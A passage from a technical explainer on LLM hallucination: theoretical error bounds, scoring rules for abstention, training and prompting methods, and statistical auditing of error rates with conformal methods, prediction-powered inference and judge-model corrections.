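- **A wrong date above the threshold.** Each wrong date makes up 1/(2 × 364) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/364. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **A valid answer below the threshold.** If such answers have probability q in the training distribution, they add q/2 to the classification error. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of q to answers below the threshold. At most 2/364 of this can fall on valid answers, because there are only two, the right date and "I don't know". The rest falls on wrong dates.

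Adding the two gives

err ≥ 2 err_IIV − V/E − δ,

where err is the probability that the model's response is wrong and err_IIV is the share of mistakes in the test. When questions differ, V is the largest number of valid answers to any question and E the smallest number of wrong ones.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to answers above the threshold. A small δ is a weaker form of calibration than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would improve the model's fit to the training text, so training would not yet have reached a minimum of the loss.

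For birthdays missing from the training data, no method can do better than a coin toss on the test. If questions about them make up 20% of the probability, err_IIV is at least about 10%, so err is at least about 20%. This recovers the earlier result. The full bound for arbitrary facts holds with 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

Here sr is the share of the n training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, ignoring abstentions. Kalai and colleagues also construct a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(E′ + 1) + 13/√n, where E′ is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

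The correction terms can be large. The table gives the lower bound on the error rate that holds with 99% probability when 20% of the training examples appear once and miscalibration is zero.

| Training examples | Kalai–Vempala, a million false statements per true one | Kalai–Vempala, 364 false statements per true one | 2025 bound, 364 wrong answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | No bound | No bound |
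| 1 million | 19.4% | No bound | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | No bound | 18.9% |

With only 1,000 examples, neither formula guarantees anything close to 20%. In the 2025 bound, the sampling term alone is 2.4, so the right side is far below zero. The Kalai–Vempala bound doesn't apply to the birthday case at this confidence level with any amount of data, because its third term is fixed at 300/364, or 0.82. The 2025 version reduces the corresponding term to 2/364.

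### Why the bounds do not give an assistant's error rate

Both results are lower bounds, so a real model's error rate can be much higher. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error, including false statements in the training text, questions unlike those in training, computationally hard problems and models that fit a task poorly. The letter D appears once in "DEEPSEEK", but when they asked DeepSeek-V3 to count it in ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3. A count of rare facts would not have predicted this error.

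The 2025 bound applies to the per-question error rate. It also holds for the per-answer rate, which can't be lower. At 80% coverage, a minimum of 7.7% per question implies at least 9.6% per answer.

People outside the company that trained a model can seldom count the facts in its training text. Even with the text, they would have to recognise different wordings of the same fact. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact that many websites copied into one that appears once. The bounds also assume that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate can be higher than an estimate based on the counts.

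Post-training makes the bounds even less informative. Both papers reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show the same loss of calibration after post-training as in the smaller models discussed earlier. These plots measure a different kind of calibration from the one in either bound, but they suggest that post-training can make the miscalibration term large. If sr is 20% and δ is 25%, the formula gives a minimum error rate below zero, so the actual rate could be low or high. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training can preserve errors because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining.

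An assistant can also avoid the errors by declining to answer or by looking facts up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although other researchers have claimed it is inevitable more generally. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors but is badly calibrated as a model of language. Retrieval also helps an assistant avoid errors when it puts the relevant fact in the prompt, though the assistant may still guess when its search finds nothing.

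Even for base models, calibration forces the errors, while good prediction alone does not. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Fewer than 1% of its outputs are false, yet its log loss, the usual measure of predictive quality, exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is a small difference for a long text.

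They also note that real facts overlap, that some can be partly predicted from others, and that documents usually contain several facts. They think these departures from the theory could make the true minimum error rate lower than the bound.

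## Choosing when the model should abstain

To use a risk estimate, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The model, or software around it, then withholds every answer whose estimated risk is above that threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention. Finding it takes no ground-truth labels, but without them it is much harder to know how many of the remaining answers are wrong.

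### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer customers' questions. A wrong answer costs £40 to put right. An abstention costs £6, because an employee answers instead, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability r of being wrong, giving it costs £40r on average, and abstaining costs £6. The firm should therefore give the answer only if r is below 6/40, or 15%. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, and the rule is now called Chow's rule.

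Benchmarks express the same rule in points. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the benchmark's designer sets

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The corresponding risk threshold is 1 − t.

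The rule gives the right decision only if the model's estimated probability is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. At t = 0.75, an answer that the model rates 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 by that estimate, so the model answers. If the true probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and abstaining would have been better. Estimating 99% when the true probability is 80% does no harm, because both are above 0.75.

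### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Accuracy gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, so the penalty L and the confidence threshold t are both zero, and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. A model that picks a random date for an unknown birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. With a penalty of 3, its expected loss would be almost 3 points.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare a model that admits uncertainty with a similar model that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on accuracy, so developers who optimise for accuracy favour guessing. In the paper's example of such guessing, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to reply only if it knew.

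As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and specify the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". In OpenAI's article about the paper, they argue that developers of the widely used benchmarks must change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh those benchmarks.

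Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop this proposal in a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call a question that states its scoring an "open rubric". They reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

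The paper also reports SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but a penalty of 0.09 points per error would reverse the order. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's confident-error rate rose from 57% to 78%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

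Kalai and colleagues then tested whether different scoring rules would favour a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The accuracies and error rates in the table come from prompts that do not mention scoring, and the error rates are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give the average score when the prompt states a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

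| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Wrong per answer, no check | Wrong per answer, with check | Score, no check | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 13% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 47% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 29% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 45% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's error rate and accuracy, so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raises all four models' scores, whether or not the prompt states the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps on its own, because the models adapt to it. Without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

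The models did not adapt enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have been better. A negative score means that the share of given answers that were right is below t. At a penalty of 3, where the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong.

The argument has weak points. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use. Their three categories also don't include hedged guesses. The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher under each rule, but not whether new scoring would lead developers to build models that abstain well. Attempts to train models directly on the proposed rule, described below, have had mixed results.

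### Why the answers kept are worse than promised

In the 800-answer example, a risk threshold of 0.1 keeps 500 answers, with a predicted error rate of 5% and an actual rate of 12%. With the matching penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the operator expects an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per answer, or 250 in total. The actual average is 0.88 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.2 points, a total loss of 100.

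Answers kept by a risk threshold tend to be wrong more often than their scores predict. An answer can have a low risk score because it is safe or because the score is too low, and the threshold keeps both kinds. Suppose 400 answers have a true risk of 5% and another 400 have a true risk of 25%. In each group, 80% of answers get the correct score and 20% get the other group's score. The average score is 15%, which matches the true average risk. But the 400 answers with a score of 5% consist of 320 safe answers and 80 risky ones. They contain 16 + 20 = 36 expected errors, a rate of 9%, which is nearly double the predicted 5%. The answers with a score of 25% have a true rate of 21%.

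A risk score that is calibrated at every value avoids the problem. It would be 9% and 21% for these two groups, and the mean risk of the answers kept at any threshold would equal their expected error rate. However, papers usually report the ECE, which is an average over all answers. If the kept answers are a share c of the total and consist of whole groups, their predicted and actual error rates can differ by as much as ECE/c, so the possible gap grows as the threshold gets stricter. Even with a low ECE of 0.02, if an operator keeps only the most confident tenth of the answers, the gap can reach 20 percentage points, such as a predicted error rate of 1% and an actual rate of 21%.

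Whether the gap matters depends on the costs. With a risk threshold of 15%, the firm above is right to give the 500 low-risk answers even though 12% are wrong instead of 5%. If an abstention cost only £4, the threshold would be 10%, and giving these answers would cost £400 more than withholding them. An operator without labels can at least calculate how far off the estimate could be before the decision changed.

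### Training a model to respect a threshold

The most direct way to get a model to abstain is to include the penalty for wrong answers in its training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

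This version failed. The refusal rate hardly changed with the stated t, and the model declined problems even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. At t = 0.99 the penalty is 99, so a few problems with high thresholds can dominate an update.

Their better method leaves t out of the training. The model states a confidence p with its answer, and software later withholds the answer if p is below the chosen t. To get a suitable reward, they rescale the points to lie between −1 and 1 and average them over all values of t. The result is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is

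2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model reports 70%, but 0.45 if it reports 90%.

Another version uses the critic, a network that some reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the model to predict its reward. The table compares both versions with the original model and GPT-5 on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed form of ECE.

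| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

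On mathematics, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, produced an AUROC of 0.786 and a calibration error of 0.560, so most of the gain comes from the new reward.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill, because the SimpleQA results improved although the training used only mathematics. The ranking of answers by confidence did transfer to some extent, but a threshold would not have. They report that, with a threshold of 0.5, the model trained to state its confidence gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54.0% of SimpleQA questions. Since only 5.8% of its answers were right, at least 89% of those it gave with a confidence of 0.5 or more must have been wrong. On BeyondAIME, a mathematics benchmark, the same figure is at most 36%, so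 an operator who had checked the threshold only on mathematics would not have foreseen the error rate on SimpleQA.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues also trained a model on stated thresholds in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They compared four variants of the training, with three runs of each, using Qwen3-14B and 504 questions from TriviaQA. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, which implies the same decision as the penalty above but keeps the points small. One variant used a fixed penalty of 0.75 whatever threshold the prompt stated.

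None of the planned comparisons between variants showed a reliable difference. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points in the variant trained on each question at all three thresholds, and by 2.2 points in the fixed-cost variant, whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same question. If all eight responses are answers rather than abstentions, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2 and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The model learns how heavily errors are penalized only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions, and a model that rarely abstains produces few of those. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains their results, or that reinforcement learning cannot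 teach abstention.

### Selecting answers with a separate model

Terven and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which answers to release. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong, and calibrated its scores on another 500 labelled questions. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

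The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The score is the average points per question, and the trained model is the variant that scored highest on both datasets.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong per answer | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Wrong per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best trained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
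| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Three training runs of the selector took 1.9 hours of computing time, while twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours. Refitting the P(True) score with the same 8,000 labels barely changed its results, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. The selector had learned to judge answers using the question and the answer's wording, and rescaling a single score cannot add that information.

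Every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, a version of the Natural Questions set, where the team reused the TriviaQA calibration. The selector's results at each threshold show what happened:

| Dataset | Threshold t | Error rate allowed | Coverage | Wrong per answer | Wrong per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 35% | 41% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 15% | 20.9% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
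| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 35% | 14.7% | 45.7% | 6.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 15% | 4.3% | 33.8% | 1.5% |

The selector became more cautious on the unfamiliar questions, but not cautious enough. At t = 0.85, at most 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but a third were. That figure comes from about 65 answers over three runs. It may also be too high, because the graders accepted only answers that matched a listed one. A reviewer, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, checked 62 responses marked wrong from the two datasets and found that 40 were right. The sample was not random, so this share can't be applied to all the errors. After the corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to show whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

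### Announcing the stakes in the prompt

Prompting takes the fewest resources and works with any model that returns text. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three elements in one prompt: an instruction to state confidence, the score for each outcome, and five short principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

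To find out whether the model had abstained on the right questions, the researchers then asked it for a best guess on every question it had declined. Counting these guesses, GPT-5 mini with this prompt had declined 64% of the PopQA questions it got wrong and answered 81% of those it got right. The table gives its results with four methods. The last column is calculated from the announced payoffs and each method's published coverage and error rate.

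| Method, GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Wrong per answer | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Threshold on stated confidence, same coverage | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |

Abstaining on every question would have earned 0.40. The I-CALM prompt was therefore a large improvement on no instructions, but the model still answered too often for the stakes stated in the prompt. Its error rate was 35.5%, above the 30% that a threshold of 0.7 allows. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty worked better for this model but not in general, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama given the same instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions.

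Of the three models tested, GPT-5 mini gave the least favourable result. Averaged over all three, I-CALM separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at the same coverage. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of the three elements, and that asking models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately. An operator can use the prompt without labels, but setting the payoff to 0.4 does not guarantee a particular error rate.

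### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal abstention does provide a guarantee about errors, by setting the threshold on a sample of labelled questions. Suppose an operator has 199 of them and wants at most 10% of new questions to end in a wrong answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the model's answer to every labelled question.
2. For each possible risk threshold, count the wrong answers that it would release.
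3. Choose the most permissive threshold that releases at most 19.

The limit is 19 because the new question could be an error too. At the chosen threshold, the 199 labelled questions and the new one therefore contain at most 20 released errors. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that it is one of those errors is at most 20/200, or 10%. This step requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and new questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

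The method works with any score, however badly calibrated. A poor score only makes the threshold stricter, so the model answers fewer questions.

However, the guarantee covers the error rate per question, which Terven and colleagues note is different from the error rate among released answers. A 10% limit per question allows 20% of released answers to be wrong at 50% coverage, and 50% at 20% coverage. At t = 0.65, their selector released wrong answers to 6.6% of TriviaQA questions and 6.7% of NQ-Open questions, so a 10% limit would have held on both. Yet 16% of the released answers were wrong on one dataset and 46% on the other.

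Limiting the confident-error rate takes a different calculation, because a stricter threshold can raise this rate. One form of risk control starts at a strict threshold and tests whether the error rate among the labelled answers above it is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the released answers are wrong, the operator needs at least 29 labelled answers with no errors, or 46 with one. If the test succeeds, the operator loosens the threshold and tests again, stopping at the first failure. The operator must fix the order of the thresholds in advance. Picking the best result from many thresholds would bring back the selection effect, this time because some thresholds do well by chance.

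Both guarantees need labels because both procedures count errors. A judge model's verdicts can replace the labels, but the guarantee then covers only the errors the judge detects. If the judge accepts a third of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a 10% limit on the measured error rate allows a true error rate as high as 15%.

The labelled questions must also come from the same population as the new ones. A threshold set on trivia is not guaranteed to work for search queries, and one set on last year's questions is not guaranteed to work if customers have started asking about a new product. Even within one population, the limit applies only to the average error rate. If nine tenths of the questions are about geography and one tenth are about law, an overall error rate of 10% could mean 5% in geography and 55% in law.

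### What an operator can set without labels

An operator can choose the coverage, meaning the share of answers to release, without labels. One way is to rank the answers by risk score and release a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as 60%. This is often the natural choice when the limit is practical, for example when employees can take over at most 300 of the 800 answers. The score need not be calibrated, because only the ranking matters. An operator can also set a threshold on the score and count how many answers it withholds.

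The per-question error rate also cannot exceed coverage, because a model that answers 10% of questions can give wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. Withholding answers cannot raise that rate. In the 800-answer example, keeping only 500 answers lowers it from 12% to 6% of the original 1,000 questions.

The error rate among the released answers has no such ceiling. It can even rise as the operator withholds more answers if the score ranks wrong answers as safer than right ones, as several confidence signals did on PopQA. Without labels, an operator can follow a rule such as "release the 500 answers with the lowest scores" exactly, but cannot tell whether the released answers meet the limit in a rule such as "release only answers with a risk below 10%".

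## Checking the estimate against a small set of verified answers

Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption that might not hold for the unchecked answers. If people can verify a few hundred of those answers, the operator gets an error rate that does not depend on the assumption and can see how far off the label-free estimate was. This works only if the checked answers are a random sample and the checkers are nearly always right.

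### Drawing and checking the sample

An audit has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a confident error before anyone looks at the answers, including what to do with hedged, partly correct and very long replies.
2. Draw answers at random from real use over a stated period, leaving out abstentions. A question that users asked fifty times should have fifty chances of selection.
3. Draw a larger share of the low-risk answers than of the others, and record how likely each answer was to be picked.
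4. Ask people who know the subject to verify each answer against a reliable source, without showing them its risk score.
5. Reweight the results to undo the oversampling, and report the error rate with a confidence interval.

Step 2 rules out test questions written by the operator's staff, because staff tend to ask about things they know. Step 3 is needed because users see and act on the low-risk answers, and any errors among them are ones the score missed. Step 4 is needed because a checker who sees a risk of 0.02 may look less carefully for mistakes, which would make the score seem better than it is.

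In the 800-answer example, the risk function gives 62.5% of answers a risk of 0.05 and the other 37.5% a risk of 0.25. If the operator checks 300 low-risk answers and finds 36 errors, and checks 100 high-risk answers and finds 20, the raw error rate is 56/400, or 14%, but low-risk answers are over-represented in it. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.625 × 12% + 0.375 × 20% = 15%. Compared with sampling the groups in proportion to their size, oversampling low-risk answers lowers the standard error for that group from 2.1 to 1.9 percentage points but raises the standard error for the overall rate from 1.8 to 1.9.

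Checkers won't be able to determine whether some answers are correct. If they find 60 of 400 answers wrong and can't decide on another 20, the error rate in the sample is between 15% and 20%. Dropping the undecided answers would give 60/380, or 15.8%, but this may be too low because those answers probably concern obscure subjects, where models make more mistakes.

An audit measures the error rate but leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. Bouchard and Chauhan argue that reviewing a random subset is unlikely to be enough in high-risk applications, and that operators also need an automatic score for every response.

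### How many answers to check

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/d²

random checks. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 456.

| True error rate | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 15% | 196 | 1,225 | 4,898 |
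| 30% | 323 | 2,017 | 8,067 |

The number of checks needed is almost the same for a million answers as for ten million. It falls noticeably only when the sample would be a sizeable part of the whole. With 10,000 answers in total, for example, it falls from 8,067 to about 4,470. If the operator wants the error rate for just one batch of 800 answers, the operator needs about 291 checks instead of 456.

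The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one user may ask five questions about the same product and get the same mistake in each answer. If every user contributes five answers and errors in the same user's answers have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the operator needs about 1,000 checks instead of 456. Sampling one answer per user avoids this problem but underweights heavy users unless the operator corrects for it.

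Checkers may find no errors in a sample even when the true error rate is above zero. If the rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 answers would contain no errors only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time, so finding none in 300 puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 1%. For n checked answers with no errors, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

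The usual interval also works badly when there are only a few errors. For 5 errors in 100 answers, it runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, runs from 2.2% to 11.2%.

### Correcting the label-free estimate with the checks

Prediction-powered inference combines a small verified sample with scores for a much larger number of unchecked answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. With Z equal to 1 for a wrong answer and r for the estimated risk, the corrected error rate is

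(mean of r over the N unchecked answers) + (mean of Z − r over the n checked answers).

Suppose the mean estimated risk over 10,000 unchecked answers is 12.5%. The operator has another 400 answers verified, this time chosen at random. Of these, 62 (15.5%) are wrong, and their mean estimated risk is 13%. The sample's error rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than its mean estimated risk, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is 12.5% + 2.5% = 15%. This is lower than 15.5% because the sampled answers happened to have a slightly higher mean estimated risk than the other 10,000.

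The standard error has one part for each set of answers:

√( s²(Z − r)/n + s²(r)/N ),

where s² stands for a variance. Say that 30 of the 240 low-risk answers in the sample are wrong, and 32 of the 160 high-risk ones. Then Z − r is 0.95 for 30 answers, −0.05 for 210, 0.75 for 32 and −0.25 for 128, and its variance is 0.133. The variance of r over the 10,000 answers is 0.0094. The standard error is therefore √(0.133/400 + 0.0094/10,000) = 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 11.4% to 18.6%.

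The original 12.5% lies inside this interval, so 400 checks are not enough to show that the label-free estimate was wrong. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.5 percentage points would require about 1,600 checks.

The risk scores did not make the result more precise either. Counting the errors in the 400 answers gives 15.5%, with the same standard error of 1.8 points. The scores in this example barely separate wrong answers from right ones, so subtracting them from the outcomes removes almost none of the variation. Suppose a better score gives a tenth of the answers a risk of 0.80 and the rest 0.05, and that the true error rates in the two groups are 78% and 8%. The mean risk is still 12.5% and the true rate is still 15%, but the standard error falls to 1.5 points. A direct count would need about 600 checks to reach the same standard error.

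A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a number λ, which the operator chooses to minimize the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 ignores the scores and gives the direct count. In a large sample, the estimate with the best λ therefore has no more variance than the direct count. For the weak score in the example, the best λ is about 0.4.

The method works for any score, however badly calibrated, as long as the checked and unchecked answers come from the same population and the score was fixed before the checks. If the operator also wants to use the 400 answers to improve the score, the operator can split them into parts and use each part to correct a score fitted on the others. For quantities that are not simple averages, *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) gives a version that resamples the data many times instead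 of using a variance formula.

### Mistakes in the grading

These calculations all treat the checkers' verdicts as the truth. Suppose checkers miss 5% of the errors and wrongly reject 2% of the right answers. With a true error rate of 5%, they report 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.7%. With a true rate of 1%, they report 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. When errors are rare, wrongly rejecting even a small share of the right answers can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

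String matching, in which a program accepts only answers that match a listed one, produces many more false alarms. If it rejects 10% of right answers because of their wording, a true error rate of 15% is measured as 23.5%. In the review that Terven and colleagues reported, most of the responses that string matching had marked wrong were right. A faulty reference answer makes any grader that relies on it, human or automated, mark right answers wrong. It can also hide errors, because a model that repeats the reference's mistake is marked right.

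Grading mistakes also distort comparisons between hallucination detectors and can favour a bad one. Suppose that 68 of the 680 right answers in the 800-answer example use unusual wording and a string matcher marks them wrong. A detector that measures exact agreement among samples might give a high risk to these 68 answers and the same low risk to everything else, including the 120 real errors. Its AUROC is (68 + 120/2)/188 = 0.68 against the string matcher's grades but 0.45 against the truth, which is worse than guessing. The detector scores higher against the matcher's grades because both penalise unusual wording.

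An operator can estimate how often the graders err by having a second person or a panel regrade a random subset of the sample against the original sources. The subset should include both answers that the first grader accepted and answers that they rejected.

### Correcting a judge model's count

Judge models are much cheaper than people. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a verified label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. A judge model can grade every answer, and people can check a few hundred of them to find out how often the judge is wrong.

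Let w be the share of answers that the judge flags as wrong, a the share of errors that it catches, and b the share of right answers that it passes. If θ is the true error rate, then w = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), so

θ = (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge flags 15% of answers, catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct answers, the corrected error rate is 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%. If the judge catches only 60% of errors, the rate is 0.10/0.55, or 18.2%.

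*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and shows when the uncorrected count is too high or too low. For the judge above, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true error rate is 20%. The judge flags too many answers below that rate and too few above it.

The catch rate is the hard part to measure because only real errors provide evidence about it. With an error rate of 13.3%, 400 random answers contain about 53 errors, so an estimated catch rate of 80% has a 95% margin of 11 points. That margin alone means the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 11.6% to 15.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to choose how many right and wrong answers go into the calibration set, which shortens the interval. But in an audit of real use, nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone checks them.

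Checking 400 answers to calibrate a judge may be no better than counting the errors in those 400 directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the calibrated estimate has lower variance than the direct count, assuming an unlimited number of judged answers. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time when the error rate is 50%, 91% when it is 15%, and 96% when it is 5%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

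Prediction-powered inference can use the judge's verdicts in place of risk scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance in large samples is always smaller than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give these results for the judge above, which catches 80% of errors, with 400 checked answers and 10,000 that only the judge has graded:

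| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Counting errors in the 400 answers | 1.70 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.73 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.37 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.21 |

PPI++ is therefore the best choice if the 400 answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen correction has advantages if the 400 come from a different source.

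The formula can also fail badly. Its denominator, a + b − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. If the judge above flagged 4% of answers, the formula would give an error rate of −1.3%, which shows that the assumed false-alarm rate is too high for these answers.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports 35 values with this correction, and 30 of them are accuracies above 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval is above 100%. This is probably partly because the input was how often each judge was right, while the formula needs the share of answers that the judge passes. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the formula then gives (0.80 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 1, or 100%, and it gives more than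 that in any condition where the judge does better than its average. The paper treats the corrected values as a diagnostic and relies on the uncorrected ones.

### What the usual metrics leave out

With verified answers, an operator can also measure how good the risk scores are, but each of the common metrics can mislead.

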